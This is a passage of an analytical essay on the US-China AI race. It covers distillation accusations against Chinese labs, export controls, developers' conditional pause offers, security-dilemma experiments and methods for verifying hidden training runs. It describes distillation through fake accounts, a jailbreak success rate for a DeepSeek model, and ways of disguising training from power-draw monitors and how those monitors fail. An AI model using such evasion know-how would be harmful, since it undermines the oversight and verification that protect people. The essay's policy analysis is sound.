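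Anthropic then traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The evidence is detailed, but it comes from the accuser, and outsiders cannot examine the logs. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

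The US government soon took up the accusation in an April White House memo, which accused mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar complaint in June about operators linked to Alibaba. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: the four that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believed the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

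The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported, but Anthropic's figures can't support a claim that strong. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure how much China's AI sector depends on the practice. A count of exchanges with Claude doesn't show how much those exchanges improved the models trained on them.

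In July, US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) replied that the distillation charge lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Both could be true, but defending the practice as normal makes the denial less reassuring. The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for the accusation to be plausible. MiniMax's quick switch weakens that argument, because a company that can start querying a new model within a day could release its own soon afterward.

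After the September advisory, the Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded smears. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that the ministry did not address any of the allegations about particular companies, that distillation is not obviously illegal, and that American developers face lawsuits over training material they did not license. When the first accusations appeared, Lichtenberg (2026) drew a comparison with Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

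ByteDance's case gives some reason to think that Anthropic bases its accusations on evidence and not just nationality. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. As of August 2026, Anthropic had not accused ByteDance. If Anthropic only wanted to discredit its Chinese competitors, it would have had little reason to spare one of the largest. But Anthropic's ownership rule bars both ByteDance and MiniMax, so ByteDance's restraint did not gain it access.

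A developer short of chips may see distillation as defensive, the only way to avoid falling far behind. Anthropic calls it industrial espionage. If a model's answers belong to the company that made it, collecting them through false accounts takes something from a rival and is aggression whatever the motive. The offence is closer to breaking the terms of service if the answers belong to whoever paid for them.

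The countermeasures are ambiguous too. Anthropic checks identities more strictly, looks for suspicious patterns, shares what it finds with other companies and the authorities, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. These measures make copying harder, but from Beijing, American companies pooling intelligence with their government could easily look like a campaign against Chinese industry. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called Anthropic's distillation accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). An examiner trusted by both countries could test the accusations against a sample of the logs without revealing Anthropic's detection methods to the companies it accuses.

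### Buying chips, and stopping rivals from buying them

A developer that stockpiles compute protects itself against shortages and against being outpaced, but the same chips also allow it to outpace others. In 2026 Anthropic announced a deal for computing capacity from SpaceX together with higher usage limits for its customers, which suggests that it needed the chips to serve them. But a developer can quickly switch chips from serving customers to training, and outsiders would see no change. Figures for how Anthropic divides its compute between the two would help, if a rival could trust them.

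Export controls limit a rival's access to advanced chips. In December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and urged the government not to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China.

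The *2028* paper, published the following May, set a target of a 12 to 24 month lead for American models. Anthropic estimated that they were at least several months ahead, and argued that tighter controls and action against distillation could lock in the longer lead. It cited one analysis that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The company says it fears that the Chinese government would use frontier AI to automate repression, strengthen its army and break into foreign computer systems.

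The testimony and the rules that follow from it are public, but people can still disagree about their purpose. Chhabra accuses the Chinese Communist Party of seeking "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, then offers recommendations to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI". A Chinese official could quote the second phrase as evidence that the United States seeks dominance too. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

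The controls also tend to spread. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who found that every few years the army wanted to guard new territory on the approaches to India. "Those gateways are getting further and further away from India," he complained. The early American controls covered advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic now wants the government to tighten rules on servicing those machines, on foreign data centres where Chinese companies use American chips, and on access to the models themselves. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai read the distillation charge as a sign that future sanctions would target models and algorithms more directly.

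Each extension of the controls closes a gap left by the last one, but a rival cannot easily see where the extensions would stop. Stated conditions for easing the controls would help a rival tell a precaution from an attempt to keep China behind permanently. None of the *2028* paper's three recommendations includes such conditions, although the paper supports talks with Chinese experts on safety.

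### Powerful models held for defence

A model that helps its owner find and fix software flaws can also find flaws for the owner to exploit. Jervis described a similar problem with submarines. Submarine missiles are good for retaliation but poor for destroying other submarines, so both sides can have them and feel safe. But a country that wants to be sure its own submarines are hard to find has to study how to hunt them, and then it can hunt the other side's.

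Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026, shows how a model used for defense can look threatening to a rival. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. By the same reasoning, Chinese officials have reason to fear that the American government could use Mythos to penetrate Chinese infrastructure.

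Defensive use leaves evidence. A patch for Firefox protects Chinese users as well as American ones, and anyone can check that it exists. But a rival cannot confirm that the developer reported every flaw it found, and would worry about any that the developer or its government kept to use later.

Withholding a model from general release keeps it away from criminals and from developers who would train their own models on its outputs. But only the developer and its partners can then use the strongest model, and Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their own successors. A rival can't tell from outside whether a company is withholding a model for safety or to get ahead. To tell, it would need to know how long the company had been using the model internally, and for what.

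### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some safety policies are defensive measures too, because they protect a developer from being bound by rules that its rivals ignore. In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that a rival's unsafe system would raise the danger to the world anyway and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

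The last condition would set a floor if companies could see each other's safeguards accurately, but it fails when they underestimate each other. Suppose two companies each rate their own safeguards at 10 out of 10, follow a rule of staying one point above the other, and underestimate each other by three points. The first sees a 7 and drops to 8. The second sees a 5 and drops to 6. The first then sees a 3 and drops to 4, and at each step the company lowering its safeguards believes it is still above the other.

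Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar clause. If a competitor was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The policy also committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

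A player in an assurance game would reason this way, but a committed racer would say the same thing. A rival can learn more from the older kind of clause, because it requires the developer to point to something a competitor has done. A developer that published its evidence before loosening its safeguards, and restored them once the competitor improved, would be behaving as a defensive player should. If a developer instead drops a promise in advance because it expects rivals in general to race, they have no such way to check whether it is acting defensively.

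### Whether a lead buys safety

Critics argue that such measures create the danger they are meant to prevent. Chip controls give Chinese developers a stronger reason to distil American models, the distillation becomes an argument for more controls, and the Chinese government threatens to retaliate. The critics add that a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries. Anthropic replies to this last point that China already hacks foreign governments and companies, and that its army uses DeepSeek's models.

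The main reply is that a lead gives a careful developer more time. In the *2028* paper, Anthropic argues that companies in a close race will release models sooner and test them less, and that governments will hesitate to regulate. It also argues that Chinese developers take less care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and in a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about publication and resistance to misuse, but weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers would keep control of a much more capable system.

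Mythos is the best example in favour of the reply. Because no rival had an equivalent model yet, Anthropic could give defenders a head start. Jervis also supports part of the reasoning. A state that can withstand being cheated does not have to respond to the first ambiguous sign of danger. But he warned that when a state gets this security by being stronger than other states, those states become more vulnerable and arm themselves. A 24-month American lead might let American developers relax, but it would give Chinese developers more reason to hurry.

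A lead over China would also leave competition between American developers unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI were only a few points apart on Epoch AI's combined score in November 2026, and either could still cut testing for fear of falling behind the other. A lead improves safety only if whoever holds it uses some of it to slow down. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause three months before it published its case for a lead.

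*2028* also leaves out the possibility that both countries agree to slow down. Its two futures are a commanding American lead and a neck-and-neck race. Jervis reproduces a British army memo of 1903 with a similar omission, about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis points out, the writer never mentioned that neither might build.

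A rival could learn more about the purpose of some measures than of others, even with the developer's help. The table lists the measures from easiest to hardest to distinguish by purpose.

| Measure | Distinguishability | What a rival sees | What would suggest a protective purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security around weights | High | Stronger locks | Little more is needed, since only a thief loses |
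| Cyber-capable models for defence | Medium | Patches, and a model that could also attack | Prompt reporting of flaws, including in software that rivals use |
| Safety policies that loosen if rivals do not match them | Medium | The published wording | Published evidence about the rival, and safeguards restored when it improves |
| Bans on rival customers | Medium | A public rule based on ownership | Exceptions for safety testers |
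| Guarding against distillation | Medium to low | Blocked accounts and public accusations | Logs opened to an examiner both sides trust |
| Lobbying for export controls | Low | Public testimony and widening rules | Stated conditions for easing the controls |
| Amassing compute | Low | Buildings, power and chip orders | Credible figures for how much goes to training |
| Keeping the strongest models in-house | Low | An announcement, or nothing | Disclosure of how long and for what the company uses them |
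| Secrecy about research | Very low | Silence | Publishing the size and testing of training runs, but not the methods |

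## Fear or ambition: the evidence on motives

A developer that hoards chips, hides its research and lobbies against its rivals may be afraid of them, or it may want to beat them. Both motives fit what outsiders see today, but they would lead to different behaviour once the developer had convincing evidence that its rivals had slowed. A fearful developer would slow down too, as in an assurance game, while an ambitious one would carry on, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and might speed up because slower rivals are easier to beat.

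No frontier developer has yet had that kind of evidence about all its rivals, so nobody knows how one would respond. But experimenters can recreate the situation on a small scale by having people play the same game with and without a threat.

### Attacking out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which nobody could make money by attacking. Two players each start with 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds to decide whether to attack by pressing a button. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and cannot retaliate. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to press except the fear that the other player will. A spiteful player might press anyway, to finish with 1,400 yen against the other's 500.

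To separate fear from spite, the experimenters ran a second version in which only one player had a button and so had no attack to fear. According to *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), almost half of the players attacked when both had buttons, but only one in 26 did when the other player had none.

Attacking paid better on average than waiting. If both players are equally quick, R is 1,500, T is 1,400, S is 500 and P is 950, the average of striking first and being struck. These payoffs give a restraint threshold of about 82%, but only about half of the players held back.

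The 2017 experiment repeated the two-button game with 176 students at Hokkaido University, but victims lost less, 500 yen out of 1,000, and 19% of players attacked. The smaller loss also lowered the threshold to 67%, and since 81% of players held back, waiting was now the better choice. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* suggests that players attacked less because they had less to lose, but says only an experiment varying the damage could confirm this. The students also showed no special hostility to outsiders. The experimenters had sorted them by whether they preferred the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky, and they attacked members of their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate.

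In a Chinese version of the game, reported in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* (Liu, Song and Li, 2022), 57% of players attacked when both had buttons, and 32% attacked when their partner had none. The threat therefore added 24 percentage points, compared with about 46 in the original. Some players may have misunderstood the game, since the instructions asked them to protect their money and those facing a harmless partner still rated their worry about an attack at 1.9 out of 10 on average.

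Liu and colleagues then added a blue button, which cost both players the same small sum and prevented any further attack. Among players under threat, 46% chose it and 13% still attacked, while 17% of those facing a harmless partner attacked. So roughly 15% of players attacked whether or not they were in danger, and most of those who had attacked out of fear stopped once they had another way to be safe.

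Real rivalries between countries affect how often people attack in experimental games. Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017), in *War or Peace?*, had American, Chinese and Japanese students play for cash against people identified only by nationality. The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots, and students who thought two countries were in sharper competition attacked more. In a second experiment, 127 American adults first watched CNN interviews about economic ties between the United States and China. Those who saw a favourable account attacked Chinese players less often, but Japanese players just as often. An unfavourable account made viewers angrier about China's rise and more likely to attack. Jing and colleagues concluded that most of the attacks were defensive, but the role of anger suggests that the interviews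 changed more than viewers' fear.

### Arming out of fear

A developer has years to prepare, so longer games may be more relevant than 60-second ones. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a game in which two players accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round, either can "deactivate" the other, who loses everything earned so far, earns far less from then on and can never retaliate. They compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and much less hostility where the players had come to trust each other. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, report that fear led up to 80% of players in that game to deactivate the other player.

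Their own experiment added weapons, which makes it the closest laboratory equivalent of defensive preparation. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned a few dollars and could spend one dollar on a "rocket". A strike cost $1.50 and succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets. If both players had the same number, a strike ruined them both. Rockets earned nothing, so two players who were each certain the other was rational would never have bought any.

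| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
| One side starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with a chance to trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

Hiding the rockets made strikes rare because no player could be sure of winning, but the players kept arming. Similarly, developers that cannot see one another's training may have less reason to attempt a decisive attack than if they knew they were ahead, but they may still have plenty of reason to buy chips.

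After the first two versions, 82% of those who had bought rockets said they wanted insurance against being deactivated, and fewer than 5% said they had armed to strike. But in the open version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the gap appeared. Most of the people who struck must have given some other reason for arming. They may have answered honestly, since a player who buys a rocket for safety can later decide that using it is safest. Three strikes look more like spite, because they came in the last round, when the other side was already weaker and there were no more earnings to protect.

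Having the upper hand also seems to encourage attacks. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that three-person groups facing one person had the highest attack rate. The researchers had expected people to attack most often when they faced a group, because groups are more frightening. In the version of the arms race with a head start, the side that began ahead made 17 of the 21 strikes. Fear may partly explain this, because a player with a temporary lead could lose it, but opportunity clearly matters too.

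These results may not carry over directly to AI companies. The players were mostly students competing for small sums. Almost everyone who attacked in the original button game did so within the first second, while a company can discuss a training run for months. Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with expert advisers might come closer to the peaceful outcome that theory predicts, although even slight doubts about the other side's rationality can bring the arms race back. Judging by the difference between the two Japanese experiments, larger stakes could also make fear worse.

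A more serious limitation is that the experimenters deliberately removed any profit from attacking, whereas racing brings an AI developer revenue, staff and prestige. The experiments are good evidence that fear alone can make peaceful people arm and attack, but we cannot use them to estimate how much of the AI race comes from fear.

### Two weapons programmes

In a few historical cases, people who armed out of fear later learned the truth about the other side. The physicists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first, and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger in 1939. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence officers had concluded from papers captured in Strasbourg that the German project was years behind. If fear of Germany had been the only motive, the Manhattan Project should then have slowed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but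 nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The original fear may still have been real. By then the United States had another use for the bomb, against Japan. Rotblat also recalled that colleagues most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying. A project begun out of fear can continue for other reasons, and assurance about the original threat may then come too late to stop it.

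The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, later a senior official in the Soviet programme, wrote that he and his colleagues didn't believe it and assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has written that US intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information.

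In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. He resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States. President Yeltsin ordered the Soviet programme closed in 1992, but American officials still doubt that Russia ended all of it. Alibek's reaction fits the fear explanation well. The motives behind the programme as a whole are harder to judge, because an official who wanted biological weapons for their own sake would also have found it convenient to believe that the Americans were cheating.

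### Crisis games about AI

Policy researchers have had decision-makers act out an AI race to try to learn how they would behave in a real one. In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the game's three lead facilitators drew lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024, including that cooperation is a major challenge.

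That fits both explanations. The game also has every player try to develop "radically transformative AI", so some of the ambition comes from the rules. The lessons are the facilitators' impressions, whereas the laboratory experiments compare how often people attacked under different conditions.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises run by the research organisation RAND, in which participants face a national-security crisis involving artificial general intelligence and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them through its implications. According to Girven, RAND had run 52 of these two-hour sessions by October 2025, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session.

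Such participants are closer to the real decision-makers than students are. But they all advise the same government, and the organisers decide what its rival does, so the exercise can't reproduce two sides frightening each other. To learn more about motives, organisers could borrow from the button game and run the same crisis twice, once with only rumours about a Chinese project and once with a reliable inspection report that the project had stopped, then compare what the participants recommended.

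### What developers say they would do

The most direct statement from a developer is *When AI builds itself*, which the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published on 4 June 2026. It argues that AI is doing more and more of the work of AI development, and that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow down so that safety research and social institutions can keep up. If it could verify that the other leading developers had slowed, the company writes, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

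This is how a player in an assurance game would describe its preferences. It also explains why Anthropic has not already stopped. According to the report, one company could pause immediately, but this would mainly change which company led. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

However, the offer is loosely worded, since "We expect" is a forecast and not a commitment. The report notes that a credible pause must specify what would trigger it, what would end it and who would settle disputes, but the offer specifies none of these. It also doesn't define which companies count as "at or near the frontier". If the phrase includes every Chinese developer a few months behind, a single holdout would release Anthropic from its offer.

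Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that the report never mentions China, and doubts that Beijing would take part. The month before, Anthropic had written at length about China and argued for a 12 to 24 month American lead. A fearful company could argue for a lead and still make the offer, wanting the lead as protection until verification is possible. A company that simply wanted to win could also do both if it was confident that nobody would accept.

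Goldstein also writes that China's interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American lead. A Chinese official could say the same about American interest in a pause, because distrust of a rival can make even an offer to cooperate look like an attempt to get ahead.

In late July, staff at several companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without stopping development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

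*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from other companies. By early August the count had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories were anonymous, so they could not have been seeking public credit, which is some reason to think they were sincere.

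The statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the ability to pause later, not a pause now. The statement is therefore better evidence of what developers think is missing than of what they would do if they had assurance about one another's training.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone might be safer if the labs slowed down together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. This description also fits an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a company would race if all the others had stopped, and the statement doesn't address that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to addressing it when he said that pacing was "in everyone's interest". He also told reporters that OpenAI had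 helped shape the statement's language.

Employees' wishes may not decide what their employers do. In July 1945, 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese government had first refused publicly stated surrender terms. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima three weeks later. The AI statement's signatories are more powerful than those scientists were, and several help run their companies, but they answer to investors. One signatory, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

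### The commercial explanation

Sceptics say the companies race because winning is worth a great deal of money. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic published its June report a week after filing confidential paperwork for a stock offering. The company had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. Some observers wondered whether the warning was partly meant to create excitement, since a system that might soon build its successors could appeal to investors.

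The financial pressure to keep developing AI extends well beyond one company. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth depends on the same shares. A developer that announced a long slowdown would disappoint its shareholders and perhaps unsettle the wider market. It would therefore have a reason to keep going even if every rival had verifiably stopped.

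Critics also see a more calculated motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it uses talk of safety to get rules that slow its rivals. The company rejects this, but critics can point out that it withdrew its promise to pause in February. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Kaplan signed "Pacing the Frontier" five months later, which is consistent with that statement if he objects only to stopping alone.

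The capture theory fits Anthropic's proposal for a freeze, which would have kept every company in its current place when Anthropic was near the front. It doesn't explain as well why OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed the July statement, since the same freeze would have hurt OpenAI, which had just lost its position as the most valuable lab. A broader version of the theory avoids this problem, because all the large companies would gain if a slowdown kept newcomers out. That version fits less well with Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, which put some of Anthropic's revenue at risk, though the ban also hurt its Chinese rivals.

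Motives can be mixed. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's report. That seems the most plausible reading, and it would be surprising if a company of several thousand people, with outside shareholders, had only one motive.

### How much a stated preference is worth

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much a conditional offer should change a rival's view of a developer's motives. Suppose the rival thinks the developer is equally likely to be fearful or ambitious, and that every fearful developer would offer to slow down if others did. Nobody can yet verify a slowdown, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making the offer, and perhaps 80% of ambitious developers would make it too. Hearing it should raise the rival's estimate that the developer is fearful from 50% to only 56%. If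 the offer required enough sacrifice that just 20% of ambitious developers would make it, the estimate would rise to 83%.

Rivals learn little more about a developer's motives when it repeats an offer that was easy to make. In September 2026 Amodei went further, writing that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). A rival would learn more if it saw Anthropic give something up.

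Non-binding statements can still help stop a cascade of fear, as Baliga and Sjöström showed, but only if the developer making them needs no more than moderate confidence in its rival. No developer specifies in these statements how much assurance it would require. Anthropic could make its offer more informative by naming the companies that would have to slow down, the evidence it would accept and how soon it would then slow down itself. A rival that doubted the offer could then test it by supplying the evidence.

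## What can and cannot be verified about a rival's training

If two developers agreed that for a year neither would start a training run above a certain size, each would want to know where the other's chips are, what they are computing, whether the other's reported runs took place as described, and how the resulting models will behave. Outsiders can already do a fair amount to locate chips, but much less to predict how a model will behave.

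*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check compliance with an AI agreement. It distinguishes work that a developer has reported, called *declared* work, from work it has not. For declared work, a verifier has to confirm that a model came from the training its developer described and that its test results are genuine. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier has to account for the chip time in known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident about all of this, but warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. Experts disagree widely about whether special hardware could verify agreements between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports opinions ranging from two years' work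 and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's researchers estimate how many chips are inside a known building. A verifier also has to find unreported buildings. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how small a site must be to escape detection. They measure sites by the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip).

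A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

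Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think observers could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Sales records give another rough limit. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

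How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that, so a hidden site with 10,000 of them would perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements whose strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations per training run. The site would reach the lowest limit in three days but would need eight years to reach the highest, or nearly ten months with 100,000 chips. Better training methods will make these limits harder to enforce, because a dangerous model will need fewer operations and the limits will have to come down.

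*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips, record their identities and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology but does need the host's permission. Future chips could report their own locations by answering messages from servers in known places, and the delay would show how far away each chip could be. This method is secure only if the key that a chip uses to sign its answers stays secret.

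Chip production is unusually easy to monitor. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. But these suppliers' records would not show where chips that have already been sold are now, and they would not cover chips made in China from Chinese components unless the Chinese government took part.

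### What the chips are doing

Once a verifier has found the chips, it needs to know whether they are training a model or serving customers. The two produce different patterns of power use. To answer a question, a chip only runs the network forwards. In a training step, it also works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The update depends more on the speed of the memory than on the processor, so the chip's power draw briefly falls.

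Gargiulo and Kulp showed in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that an outsider can detect this pattern. They clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip trained 17 language models, answered questions with them, and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program correctly identified the kind of work from five seconds of current 97% of the time, even for models that were new to it.

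They then tried four ways of disguising training. A program prepared for other disguises, but not for the one it faced, detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, until they added a rule to detect the weight update itself, which raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time for the same result, which makes the chips harder to hide.

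Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to detect hidden training without anticipating every disguise. A program learned the patterns in a chip's supply current during permitted use, when the chip was idle or serving a model, and raised an alarm at anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

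That rate is excellent for one chip, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips it would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could not investigate them all, so they would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a one-chip experiment cannot test. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise to beat the monitor. The method depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out part of that work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which made the fault obvious. But with corrupt recordings, it could miss hidden training without raising any alarm.

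The verifier could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on the cables connecting the data centre to the outside world. It would compute a *hash* of everything that passed, a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing them. The verifier would keep the hashes and could later demand the data behind a random sample of them. A secure facility would then compare those data with the declared work. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

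Neither side would need to trust a processor supplied by the other, and the operator could see everything that reached the verifier. The device is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving the building, though it would not prevent the run itself. It exists only as a specification so far, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

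*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would put the AI chip and a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or block the chip's connections to other chips. The guarantees are called flexible because the parties could update the rules later.

Each side would have to trust that second processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply one, with the device locking if the two processors' outputs differed. They think this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. They also propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. Inspecting one device in a thousand would give a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Inspecting three in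 a thousand would raise that chance to 95%.

A more ambitious idea is to build chips that will not start a large training run until every party approves it cryptographically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype and no settled answer to what should happen if one party fails to respond.

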